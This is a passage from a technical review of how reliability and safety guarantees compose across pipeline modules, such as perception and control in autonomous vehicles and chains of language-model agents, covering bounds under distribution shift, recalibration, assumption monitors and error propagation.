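As an example of tier 1, suppose three agents each succeed on 60 missions in 100, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5. The second and third agents then each succeed on 46.5 of the first agent's 60 successful missions. These two groups must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 missions, so all three agents succeed together on at least 33% of missions. These measurements cannot guarantee a higher floor, because a possible pattern of failures gives exactly 33%.

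For larger systems, a linear programme finds the floor by minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the probability of each pattern is an unknown. These probabilities must be non-negative, add up to one and match every measurement to within its confidence interval. The floor is the lowest probability that all four agents succeed under these constraints.

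A fitted model can give a higher but unsafe answer. In the three-agent case, a common model that attributes all dependence to one hidden factor fits the same measurements but predicts that all three agents succeed on 39.2% of missions. If the true rate is 33%, more data makes the engineer more confident in the wrong figure. In simulations of this case, the model's 95% lower bound was at or below the true rate in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000. The tier 1 floor was at or below the true rate in every trial. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use tier 2 only as a diagnostic.

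Multiplying success rates can overestimate how often a longer chain succeeds, even when every pair of agents is positively dependent. For example, three agents might each succeed half the time, with each pair succeeding together 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. All three might still succeed together only 2% of the time, while multiplying their success rates gives 12.5%.

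The main demonstration used 717 missions and four agents with the same model. The individual success rates and the joint success rates of all six pairs gave a certified floor of 0.2455. Adding the joint success rates of the four groups of three raised it to 0.4116. With individual success rates alone, the floor for four agents is zero whenever their average success rate is 75% or less, so joint measurements can make a large difference.

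All four agents succeeded together on 53.3% of the missions, compared with the linear programme's floor of 41.16%. Most of this gap comes from the limited sample. If the fourteen measurements were exact, the true rate would lie between 52.7% and 53.4%. Because the agents ran on the same missions, it was also possible to count their joint successes directly. This count gives a 95% lower bound of about 50%, well above the floor. The linear programme is therefore most useful when nobody has run the complete system.

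### What the certificate covers

The certificate holds only for the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test. The paper doesn't estimate how quickly reliability might fall as the missions change, so operators can't use it to decide when to test again. Each extra agent also doubles the number of patterns to calculate, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the calculation isn't feasible for a chain of fifty agents.

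An operator can also check after every mission whether the results justify a certificate. To certify a success rate above 80%, for instance, the operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and issues the certificate if the score reaches 20. Succeeding on the first 26 missions would be enough. If the chance of success never exceeds 80% on any mission, given the earlier results, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check the score at any time without making a false certificate more likely.

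This certificate doesn't lapse when performance falls. In one test, Bhardwaj and colleagues added 340 consecutive failures after the score had passed 20, and the certificate remained in place. This is consistent with the mathematics, but the certificate is evidence only that the chance of success exceeded 80% at some point. The operator needs a separate check of whether the system still works.

### Scarce joint data and frequent replacements

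Defenders of conditional guarantees can reply that joint data are scarce. A joint test needs a complete vehicle, the right weather and a place where it can fail safely, whereas the perception team can test on stored images. Companies also replace modules often. Five versions of the perception module and five of the controller make 25 combinations, and testing each one 30,000 times would take 750,000 runs. Testing the modules separately would take only ten test campaigns, provided that each controller's conditional failure probability remains valid when the perception module changes.

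*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) shows how separate measurements can reduce the sample size. It uses one data set to bound the chance that perception fails at an obstacle and another to bound how often obstacles occur. In one example, the limits are 0.001 and 0.01, with a product of 1 in 100,000. If the testers observed no perception failures and no obstacles, about 3,700 perception samples and 370 units of driving would establish both limits with 95% confidence overall. Establishing the product directly would take about 300,000 units of driving without a failure. The smaller samples are enough only if the perception samples resemble the obstacles the car will meet.

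Engineers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts with a degree of confidence, based on simulation or on verification of the vehicle's safety subsystems, that the vehicle already meets its target. It then updates that confidence with road test results.

A fairly small joint test can also reveal that the modules' figures should not be combined. For example, the control team that tested only in clear light reported 0.999. If that figure were right, 1,000 joint runs would include about one unsafe run after a perception success, but at the true rate they would include about five. Five would be hard to explain by chance. The same test would be far too small to check a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because even if the true rate were ten times higher, 1,000 runs would probably contain no failures.

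## What is lost when the guarantee is estimated on typical upstream outputs

The control team that tested only in clear light reported a figure that was correct for its test runs but not for the mix of runs the guarantee had to cover. Any estimate of P(D | U) can have this problem because it is an average weighted by how often each accepted output occurred during testing. In the running example, 91.8% of accepted outputs came from clear runs, so the estimate of 0.99495 is much closer to the controller's success rate in clear light (0.99899) than in glare (0.95).

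The estimate averages g(y), the controller's chance of success given upstream output y, over runs from the calibration distribution, but the vehicle in use meets runs from the deployment distribution. When these distributions differ, the average can be too high even if the controller and g(y) have not changed.

### Rare outputs

The 49 unsafe runs among the 9,710 accepted ones may all involve the same kind of output. A kind that makes up 0.5% of accepted outputs could therefore lead to an unsafe run every time, and the estimate would still be 0.99495. An engineer can search the test records for such a cluster, but not for problems with outputs that never occurred in the tests.

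Suppose that estimated gaps below 4 metres make up 0.02% of accepted outputs on the test roads, and that the controller always fails with them. The team would expect about two such runs among 9,710, but the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 0.0002)⁹⁷¹⁰ = 0.14.

Missing short gaps hardly matters while they are this rare, because they lower the true P(D | U) by only 0.0002. But if the company moves the car to city traffic, where short gaps make up 5% of accepted outputs, P(D | U) falls to about 0.945, and the controller fails about eleven times as often as expected from the tests.

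Driving more on the same roads is a slow way to find such a region. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one output from the region takes about 15,000 accepted runs if its share is 0.02%, and about 300,000 if its share is 0.001%. A simulator set to produce short gaps would reveal the failure in its first few runs. But those runs estimate g(y) for short gaps, not the average over typical driving, and the engineer still has to decide how much weight to give short gaps.

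### A new environment and a new perception module

Suppose the vehicle moves to a region where 30% of runs take place in glare instead of 10%, and both modules perform as before in each kind of light. Perception now succeeds in 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.933 of runs, and joint success is 0.7 × 0.989 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.9203. If the perception team measures the new P(U) and the engineer multiplies it by the old conditional probability, the product is 0.9283, which overstates joint success by 80 runs in 10,000.

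An engineer who kept the old P(U) as well would still claim 0.9661 and be wrong by 458 runs. Most of that error comes from P(U), and the perception team can correct that part with labelled images from the new region. The other 80 runs are harder to correct for, because those images don't show how the controller performs.

In another case, the weather stays the same but perception improves. The new version succeeds in 150 of the 200 glare runs in which the old one failed. These 150 runs are also difficult for the controller, which stays safe in only 120 of them.

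| | Original | 30% glare | Better perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 0.971 | 0.933 | 0.986 |
| True P(D given U) | 0.99495 | 0.9864 | 0.9920 |
| True joint success | 0.9661 | 0.9203 | 0.9781 |
| New P(U) × old conditional | 0.9661 | 0.9283 | 0.9810 |
| Overstatement, runs in 10,000 | 0 | 80 | 29 |

The new perception module improves the pipeline, raising joint success by 120 runs, but the old conditional probability predicts a rise of 149. If the control team repeated its tests, it would find that this probability had fallen from 0.99495 to 0.9920, and it might look for a fault in the controller even though nobody had changed it.

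The old figure can also be too low. In a region without glare, the true conditional probability would be 0.99899, and the guarantee of 0.99495 would still be valid but lower than necessary. But the engineer can't count on this, because companies often move a vehicle to harder conditions once it has done well in easy ones.

### Testing the controller on true values

Control teams commonly give the controller the true state from the simulator when they test before perception is ready or want to avoid rendering camera images. The success rate in such a test estimates how the controller performs when perception makes no error. It is easy to mistake for an estimate of P(D | U) because true values always meet perception's specification.

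In the braking example, the car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres and can lose 2 metres in a step. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the estimated gap is below 12 metres, instead of the 13 metres used before. With true values it never fails, because it brakes whenever it needs to. With real estimates accurate to within a metre, it may receive an estimate of 12.3 metres when the gap is 11.5, fail to brake and let the gap fall to 9.5. Every estimate in that run meets the specification, yet no amount of testing on true values could have produced the failure.

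A test on true values can also err in the other direction, because it includes scenes, mostly in glare, in which perception would have failed. If the controller's success rate in each kind of light stayed the same, a test with accurate values in all 10,000 runs would give 0.9941, slightly below the true conditional probability of 0.99495. The two errors may partly cancel, but not reliably.

In Miao and colleagues' CARLA experiment, the car completed all 54 scenarios with true measurements but only nine with uncorrected estimates. That difference is a warning about the shortcut, but it overstates the error in a conditional guarantee, because the 45 unsafe scenarios include any in which perception broke its specification, which the guarantee does not cover. A cleaner experiment would compare the controller's success rates on true values and on accepted estimates in the same scenes.

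The pattern of the errors matters as well as their presence. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, simulated an agent that has to come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers. The agent knows its own position but receives a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. When the noise was unbiased, it succeeded in every trial in each of four data sets. Peper and colleagues then added a constant offset to the noise:

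| Offset | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 2.45 | 0.505 |
| 2.50 | 0.405 |
| 2.60 | 0.263 |
| 2.80 | 0.092 |
| 3.00 | 0.025 |

The controller was the same throughout. Nothing in its perfect record with unbiased noise indicated that success would fall from about one half to one in forty as the offset grew by a further 0.55. A control team can detect such a drop in the simulator by recording perception's actual errors and replaying the accepted ones with the correlations and biases they had on the road. The team has to repeat this for each new version of perception.

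### Two bounds on the loss

An engineer who knows how much the mix of accepted outputs has changed can bound the resulting error in the guarantee without retesting the controller. Let p(y) be the share of output y among accepted outputs in calibration, and q(y) its share in deployment. Assume that g(y) is the same in both.

The conditional probability falls by

Σ p(y) g(y) − Σ q(y) g(y) = Σ [p(y) − q(y)] g(y).

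Outputs that became more common contribute negative terms or zero, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. For the rest, g(y) is at most 1, so the fall is at most the sum of p(y) − q(y) over the outputs that became less common. This sum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other.

In the case with 30% glare, the share of glare among accepted outputs rises from 0.082 to 0.257, so the distance is 0.175. The bound guarantees a conditional probability of at least 0.99495 − 0.175 = 0.820, while the true value is 0.986. The bound is this loose because it allows for a controller that always succeeds in clear light and always fails in glare. If the control team can show that g(y) stays within a narrower range, the engineer may multiply the distance by the width of that range. With success rates of 0.95 and 0.99899,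 the width is 0.049 and the product is 0.0086, which is exactly how much the conditional probability falls.

A different bound uses the largest relative increase. If no output becomes more than k times as frequent, q(y) is at most k × p(y), and

Σ q(y) [1 − g(y)] ≤ k × Σ p(y) [1 − g(y)].

The failure rate among accepted outputs therefore grows by at most a factor of k. Glare becomes 0.257 / 0.082 = 3.12 times as frequent, so the failure rate can rise from 0.00505 to at most 0.0158, and it actually rises to 0.0136. The probability of joint success is then at least 0.933 × (1 − 0.0158) = 0.918, close to the true value of 0.9203.

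The k-fold bound is usually better for a reliable controller, because it multiplies a small failure rate instead of adding a distance to it. It gives no guarantee when deployment brings outputs that calibration never contained, since k is then infinite. The improved perception module produces such outputs if we treat the 150 newly accepted runs as a kind not previously accepted. Their share is 150 / 9,860, so the total variation distance is only 0.0152, and the floor on joint success is 0.986 × (0.99495 − 0.0152) = 0.966. We get about the same figure by counting all 150 runs as unsafe, which is sensible because nobody has tested them.

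The assumption that g(y) stays the same is easy to break by accident. Suppose the engineer records only "clear" or "glare" for each run and labels the 150 new runs "glare". The share of glare among accepted outputs then rises by a factor of 1.17, and the k-fold bound on the failure rate is 0.0059, but the true rate is 0.0080. The bound fails because the glare category now includes worse glare, which lowers the controller's success rate in that category from 0.95 to 0.926. The description of an output has to include everything that affects the controller's success and may change in deployment.

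### Why nobody can guarantee each single output from data

The k-fold bound also applies to a group within the original runs. If a group makes up a share δ of accepted outputs, looking at that group alone makes its members 1/δ times as frequent, so k = 1/δ. In the running example, any group with a share of at least 10% has a failure rate of at most 0.0505. For a share of 1%, the limit is 0.505. Below about 0.5%, the bound allows every output in the group to fail, as in the cluster of 49 failures.

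Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study prediction intervals, such as the conformal error bounds used in worst-case proofs, with guarantees that hold whatever the distribution of the data. An interval with 95% coverage may be right for 95% of a clinic's patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. A statistician can get 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients by asking for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fall in one group, they make up at most 5% of it. These intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can achieve the same guarantee with intervals that are substantially narrower on average.

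Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, showed that if a method guarantees coverage at almost every individual value of a continuous input, for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value.

A thought experiment shows why the same obstacle applies to g(y). Suppose outputs have unlimited decimal places, so no exact value occurs twice. In one world, the controller has a 99.5% chance of success with every output. In another, 99.5% of outputs always end safely, and the remaining 0.5%, scattered at random along the scale, always end in a crash. Because no output is tested twice, the two worlds produce data with the same statistical pattern. In the second world, a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence at each output must be zero at the outputs that end in a crash. The data can't be used to identify those outputs, so the method must give zero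 at least 95% of the time for almost every output, in both worlds.

Statisticians have proved results of this kind for averages as well as for intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites several for the conditional mean and median. If we score a safe run as 1 and an unsafe run as 0, g(y) is a conditional mean. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) concludes that we cannot estimate such quantities from data more accurately than we can predict future samples.

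These theorems do not apply to outputs that occur with positive probability, so a team can avoid them by using a perception module that reports one of 15 states, given enough data for each state. They also do not apply to a proof that examines the controller's program instead of sampling its behaviour. A team that has only data can assume that g(y) changes smoothly from one output to the next, which rules out fatal values scattered among safe ones, or it can settle for guarantees about groups of outputs. Barber and colleagues adapt conformal prediction to groups from a restricted class, such as points close to one another. The practical remedies for a changed distribution all rely on groups or on an assumption about what happens inside them.

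### Success rates for each condition

Software engineers faced the problem of changing inputs long before neural networks were widely used. A component's developer has to choose a mix of test inputs, but once a buyer installs the component, the rest of the system determines what it receives. In *Theory of Software Reliability Based on Components* (2001), Hamlet, Mason and Woit proposed that developers measure reliability in a form that does not depend on the mix.

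They had worked out the method in an earlier workshop paper, *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*. The developer divides the possible inputs into subdomains and publishes a failure rate fᵢ for each, like the data sheet of a mechanical part. The buyer supplies the profile, which is the share hᵢ of inputs that will fall in each subdomain. The component's reliability in the buyer's system is then

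R = Σ hᵢ (1 − fᵢ).

For a component in the middle of a chain, the buyer runs the upstream component on sample inputs and counts how many of the outputs fall in each of the middle component's subdomains.

In the paper's example, component A takes an integer x and passes the square root of |x − 13| to component B. The data sheet for B gives failure rates of 0.1 for inputs of zero or less, 0 for inputs from 1 to 100, and 0.02 for larger inputs. Given A's own input profile, about 24% of its outputs lie between 1 and 100, 76% are larger, and none are negative. B's reliability in this chain is therefore 1 − 0.757 × 0.02 = 0.985. If B's developer had tested it on integers drawn evenly from the whole range, about half would have been zero or negative, and the estimated reliability would have been 0.94. That estimate would have been correct for the test inputs but of no use to a buyer who runs B on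 A's outputs.

The paper multiplies the reliabilities of A and B and reports 0.883 for the pair, but it mistakenly treats A as always failing when its input is zero, although A never fails on that input. With the paper's stated failure rates, A's reliability is 0.996 and the product is 0.981.

The method repairs the case with 30% glare completely. The control team publishes 0.99899 for clear light and 0.95 for glare. The integrator runs perception on labelled images from the new region, finds that 74.3% of accepted outputs come from clear light and 25.7% from glare, and calculates

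0.743 × 0.99899 + 0.257 × 0.95 = 0.9864,

which is the true conditional probability. Nobody has to drive the car or rerun the controller. The weights must be shares of accepted outputs, however. With the shares of all runs, 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.9843, and joint success comes out 20 runs in 10,000 too low. This mistake is harmless here only because perception rejects more of the difficult runs.

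Reweighting helps much less for the improved perception module. Glare rises to 9.6% of accepted outputs, and reweighting lowers the predicted joint success from 0.9810 to 0.9804, but the true value is 0.9781. Most of the error remains because the new glare runs are harder than the old ones, and the data sheet gives a single figure for all glare. Hamlet and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within each subdomain, arguing that users can seldom describe them more precisely.

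An inaccurate profile can also make the estimate wrong. In his thesis, *Probabilistic Program Analysis for Software Component Reliability* (2002), Mason himself questioned whether system designers can know the profile as accurately as the method requires. In the running example, joint success is 0.989 in clear light and 0.76 in glare, so each percentage point of error in the share of glare changes overall joint success by about 0.23 percentage points. An integrator who expects 30% glare but encounters 35% will overstate joint success by more than one percentage point, even if the figures for each condition are exact.

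### Bins, and what varies inside them

The success rate for each condition is also an estimate, and the conditions that matter most may have the fewest runs. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both the shortage of data and the variation within a condition. It models perception instead of the controller, but the same reasoning applies to either module.

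Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when a neural network detects it. The chance of detection depends on the distance, and the method bounds it in three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin.
3. Widen each interval by an estimate of how much the probability changes from one side of the bin to the other.

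Step 2 alone covers only the average within the bin. In Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic test, the detection probability follows a known curve, which falls from 0.62 to 0.38 across the bin from 30 to 40 metres and passes through 0.5 at 35 metres. With plenty of data, the confidence interval for this bin would shrink towards 0.5, and an engineer who used it at 40 metres would overestimate the detection probability by about 0.12. Step 3 widens the interval by 0.24 on each side. A bin from 34 to 36 metres needs only 0.05, but it receives about a fifth of the data, so its confidence interval is wider before step 3.

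In the synthetic tests, the full method's bounds on the probability that the car is safe contained the true value at every bin width tried. Without step 3, the bounds contained the true value only when the bins were very small.

Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the change within a bin by fitting a logistic curve to all the data. Their proof assumes that the true change is no larger than this estimate. The synthetic test suited this assumption because the true probabilities followed a logistic curve exactly. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because data provide limited information about single outputs, and an engineer should be able to say why it is plausible for their module.

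The control team could use the same steps for its data sheet. The controller failed in 40 of 800 accepted glare runs and 9 of 8,910 clear ones, so by exact confidence bounds the failure rates are at most about 6.7% and 0.19%, with 95% confidence in both together. For the region with 30% glare, the weighted bound on the failure rate is 1.9%, and the true rate is 1.36%. These bounds still describe average glare, but the controller fails in 20% of the 150 runs that only the improved perception module accepts. The team would therefore also have to widen the glare interval by an estimate of how much higher the failure rate is in the worst glare.

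### Checking an old model in a new environment

Reweighting requires behaviour within each group to stay the same, so an engineer will want to test this first. Peper and colleagues offer a way to do so for perception. They divide the possible states into tiles and use calibration data to find, for each tile, an interval for the probability of each kind of estimate. A model checker then uses the worst combination of probabilities within these intervals to calculate a lower bound on the chance that the system is safe.

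When the system moves to a new environment, they collect new pairs of true states and estimates. For each tile, they update a uniform prior over the new probabilities with the new counts and draw many samples from the posterior. The fraction of samples that fall inside the old intervals is their confidence that the old model still fits that tile. The final guarantee is that, with a stated confidence, the old model fits the new environment, and if it does, the system is safe with at least the probability already verified.

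Reporting a conditional guarantee this way after a move is useful because it separates doubt about the environment from the risk of failure within it. For the waypoint-seeking agent, the verified probability of success from the usual starting point was 0.69. Confidence that the model still fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the unchanged environment, and zero for all ten environments with an offset.

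The separation looks perfect, but the cases were easy to separate because the agent succeeded in every trial in the unchanged environment and in at most 50.5% of trials in the others. Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model. A gradual change, such as a few more weeks of low sun each year, would fall in this untested range.

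Peper and colleagues also weaken the guarantee by reporting the median confidence over all tiles. They use the median because the minimum is often very low when some tile has too little data. But the median can be high even if the model no longer fits in almost half of the tiles. If perception became much worse in glare and glare accounted for a third of the tiles, the median might hardly move. As future work, they suggest giving more weight to the tiles that matter most for safety.

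Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new environment, but they include worse probabilities for the model checker to consider, which lowers the verified chance of success. The computation also grows quickly. For a simulated car that estimates its position from images, the reported guarantee of 0.9991 applies when the car starts well up the hill, at or near top speed.

### Which changes recalibration can repair

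If the old figures no longer fit, the remaining option is to estimate them again. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what this achieves for selective predictors, which act only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstain. Their coverage is the share of cases they act on, and their precision is the share of those cases they get right. Precision corresponds to a conditional guarantee whose accepting event is passing the confidence check.

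In one set of experiments, a language model sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants, and some requests are out of scope. Priye and colleagues made two separate changes. The first raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, which changes the mix of requests but not the model's behaviour on each kind. The second kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the model's confident, correct answers into errors.

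| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 0.753 | not given |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with the exact shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% of confident answers turned wrong | Collect new labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% of confident answers turned wrong | Collect new labels | none certified | 0 |

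Reweighting restored the target precision of 0.90 when the exact shares were known, but the system then acted on fewer than half of the requests. With estimated shares, precision fell short of the target, which supports Mason's doubt about profiles. When confident answers turned wrong, reweighting could not help because only the outcomes had changed, not how the requests looked. New labels fixed the milder version of this problem. In the more severe version, no threshold met the target, so the system abstained on every request.

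The same distinction applies to the car. More frequent glare changes the mix of perception outputs, and the integrator can correct for that with images alone. Worn brakes or more aggressive drivers change g(y) itself. Perception's outputs may then look exactly as they did during calibration, so reweighting them will not reveal the problem, and the control team has to collect new runs.

Monitoring detects changes in g(y) slowly. When 2.5% of confident answers became wrong, Priye and colleagues' monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. A vehicle could complete many journeys under an invalid guarantee before its operator noticed.

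The number of new labels needed depends mainly on how far the system's true error rate is below the limit. Certifying a precision of 0.90 with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing takes 179 labelled cases for a single group with a true error rate of 5%. Certifying 50 such groups at once takes 450 cases per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

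By a similar calculation, certifying that the controller's failure rate is below 1% takes about 2,000 accepted runs when the true rate is 0.5%, and about 59,000 when it is 0.9%. In the region with 30% glare the true rate is 1.36%, so the old claim is false there, however many runs are collected. The control team would have to improve the controller, accept a weaker guarantee, or tighten perception's specification so that fewer glare runs count as upstream successes. Tightening the specification raises P(D | U) if the controller tends to fail in the excluded runs, but it lowers P(U), and the probability of joint success cannot rise.

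## How upstream errors pass a success-or-failure contract

A tighter specification turns some upstream successes into upstream failures, and the chain rule gives no credit for runs that end safely after an upstream failure. The full probability of safety has two terms:

P(D) = P(U) P(D | U) + P(not U) P(D | not U).

The chain-rule product is the first term, so it is a floor on safety. In the running example the dropped term adds 0.0145.

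A success-or-failure contract also ignores differences between successes. If perception has to be accurate to within a metre, errors of 5 and 95 centimetres both count as success, although the larger one may cause far more trouble downstream.

### When the dropped term matters

The dropped term cannot exceed P(not U). In the running example the probability of safety must therefore lie between 0.9661 and 0.9951, whatever happens after a perception failure. If the vehicle only has to be safe in 95% of runs, the engineer can ignore the term. If the target is 99%, the product falls short, and the engineer has to show that P(D | not U) is at least

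(0.99 − 0.9661) / 0.029 = 0.82.

The term matters most when upstream success is rare and the car has a good fallback. In the thick-fog example, where perception succeeds in 10% of runs, the product is only 0.05. If the car pulls over whenever perception fails, and this keeps it safe in 90% of those runs, the probability of safety is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86.

Some pipelines rarely recover from an upstream failure. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' chain of two language-model agents, the first agent failed on 39% of missions, and the second succeeded on only 8% of those. The dropped term, the probability that the first agent fails and the second still succeeds, was therefore about 3%.

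P(D | not U) is hard to estimate because good perception rarely fails. The 290 failures in the running example give a 95% lower bound of about 0.45, which is precise enough for a term with so little weight. But suppose perception fails once in 10,000 runs and the vehicle may be unsafe in at most one run in 100,000. Even if the vehicle is always safe when perception succeeds, it must also stay safe in at least 90% of perception failures. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 29 failures that all end safely, and collecting them takes about 290,000 runs.

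Engineers can speed this up by injecting errors into the perception module's output, but they have to choose which errors to inject. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which a driving system classified the white side of a trailer as bright sky. A test that adds random noise to distance estimates would reveal little about how a controller handles that error.

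### A ceiling on safety when assumptions fail

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, put an upper bound on the chance of safety after a failure. They start with a proof that a system is safe under certain assumptions, for example about its starting state and sensor noise. Monitors then estimate, during operation, the probability that these assumptions hold. That estimate predicts safety well only if the system is usually unsafe when an assumption fails.

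The theorem uses a limit e₁ on the share of safe runs among those the verified model cannot produce, and a limit e₂ on the share among those it can produce but that break the assumptions. The chance of safety when the assumptions fail is then at most e₁ + e₂. If both limits describe the same distribution of runs, this chance is at most the larger of e₁ and e₂, because it is a weighted average of the safe shares in the two groups.

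An engineer cannot add this ceiling to the chain-rule floor. If the assumptions hold in 97.1% of runs, the proof guarantees safety in all of those, and at most 10% of the others are safe, then the probability of safety is between 0.971 and 0.971 + 0.029 × 0.1 = 0.9739. The range is narrow because this vehicle is rarely safe when an assumption fails. A better fallback would make the vehicle safer but the monitor less accurate, because more of its alarms would occur in runs that end safely.

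The ceiling is unnecessary if the engineer only wants to avoid overconfidence. Every run that meets the assumptions is safe, so if a monitor overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by at most e, its estimate also overstates the chance of safety by at most e.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each system had two monitors, and one way to combine them was to multiply their confidences. The table gives the average gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency of safety.

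| | Hill-climbing car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |

The product was much better than either monitor for the car, but hardly better than the first monitor for the underwater vehicle. It assumes that, given the combined confidence, the two assumptions hold or fail independently. Ruchkin and colleagues call this conservative unless the violations share a cause. But when both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes the product too low, which is safe. A shared cause is dangerous when only one assumption needs to hold, as with redundant sensors, because both can then fail together more often than independence predicts.

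### Errors that grow within their tolerances

Errors can also reach the controller without any upstream module failing. Suppose a tracking module follows perception and a planning module follows tracking. Each multiplies the error it receives by 1.5 and adds up to 0.1 metres of its own:

e(i+1) = 1.5 e(i) + 0.1 m.

A perception error of 0.1 metres becomes 0.25 metres after tracking and 0.475 metres after planning. Two more modules of the same kind would bring it to about 1.32 metres. If each module multiplied the error by 0.5 instead, the error would never exceed 0.2 metres, however long the chain.

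Suppose every team uses the same specification, an error of at most 0.5 metres. Perception can succeed with an error of 0.4 metres, which tracking increases to 0.7 metres, above the limit. Tracking could still have a high conditional success rate if perception's errors were usually close to 0.1 metres. But a new perception module with errors of 0.4 metres would meet the same specification and make tracking fail every time.

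To rule this out, the engineer has to make each module's guarantee imply the next module's assumption. The simplest way is to work backwards from the error allowed in the last module's output. If the planned path is allowed to be off by up to 0.5 metres, tracking can be off by at most (0.5 − 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.267 metres, and perception by at most (0.267 − 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.111 metres. With a third module of the same kind after perception, the limit for perception would be 0.007 metres. With a fourth, even perfect perception would not be enough, because the later modules' own errors would grow to 0.81 metres.

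The same calculation tells the engineer which module to improve. The final error is

2.25 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.475 m,

where the three contributions come from perception, tracking and planning. Removing a centimetre from perception's error therefore removes 2.25 centimetres from the planned path, while a centimetre removed from planning's own error saves only one.

These budgets assume that every error reaches its limit and that all the errors are in the same direction. If each module's own error were random and independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the final standard deviation would be √(0.225² + 0.15² + 0.1²) = 0.29 metres. This smaller figure relies on assuming independence, which the chain rule was meant to avoid. Glare that makes both perception and tracking overestimate the gap would bring the error back towards 0.475 metres.

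### Judging an error by its final cost

Setting an error tolerance for every module may reject errors that do no harm. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* instead assigns a cost to the final command and requires the probability of exceeding a cost limit to stay below a chosen value. From this it derives what an upstream module's uncertainty measure must achieve, which depends on how well the measure tracks the module's error and how later modules use it.

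In a hypothetical example, a forecasting module predicts where other cars will go, with an error of 0.2 metres in 90% of runs and 1 metre in the other 10%. A planner that always leaves a margin of 0.5 metres is unsafe in 10% of runs. If the forecaster reports high uncertainty in four-fifths of the runs with a large error, and the planner then widens its margin to 1.2 metres, only 2% of runs are unsafe, even though the forecaster's errors are the same. If the planner ignored the warnings, 10% of runs would still be unsafe, however accurate the uncertainty measure was.

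The paper applies its methods to a driving pipeline, using recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, and to a system that detects runway incursions. The driving pipeline has a forecaster, a planner and a controller. One measure of the forecaster's uncertainty is the spread of its most likely prediction, and another is how evenly it divides probability among alternative predictions.

The paper also compares whole designs by finding the set of all input errors for which the average cost stays below a limit. A larger set means a more robust design. In the tracking and planning example, with a limit of 0.5 metres on the final error, perception's error of 0.1 metres can grow by only 1.1 centimetres. If planning passed errors on without enlarging them, perception's error could grow by 10 centimetres. But an average can hide rare disasters, because a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and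 zero in the rest has the same average as a cost of 1 in every run. The paper notes that other statistics could replace the average.

### The chance that an error reaches the output

A software module sometimes produces correct output despite an error in its input. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri defined error permeability as the probability that an error in a module's input produces an error in its output. Testers can estimate it by injecting an error and comparing the output with that of an identical run without the error.

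For the two-module pipeline, permeability is close to P(not D | not U), but it excludes harm that would have happened anyway. In the running example, lighting alone accounts for about ten of the 145 unsafe runs that follow a perception failure, so permeability is about 135 / 290 = 0.47.

Like success rates, the permeabilities of modules in a chain must be conditioned on what happens upstream before they are multiplied. Suppose half of the injected errors are large. The first module stops every small error and passes every large one, so its permeability is 0.5. The second passes 10% of small errors and 90% of large ones, so its permeability on the same mix is also 0.5. But only large errors reach the second module, so the probability that an injected error passes both modules is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, not the 0.25 obtained by multiplying the two permeabilities.

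*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a similar probability to each link in a driving system and uses it to analyse a backup for perception. A learned obstacle detector works alongside a simpler one that uses laser scans. The simpler detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This limit determines a speed at which the car can always stop in time. The backup brakes if the learned detector misses an obstacle.

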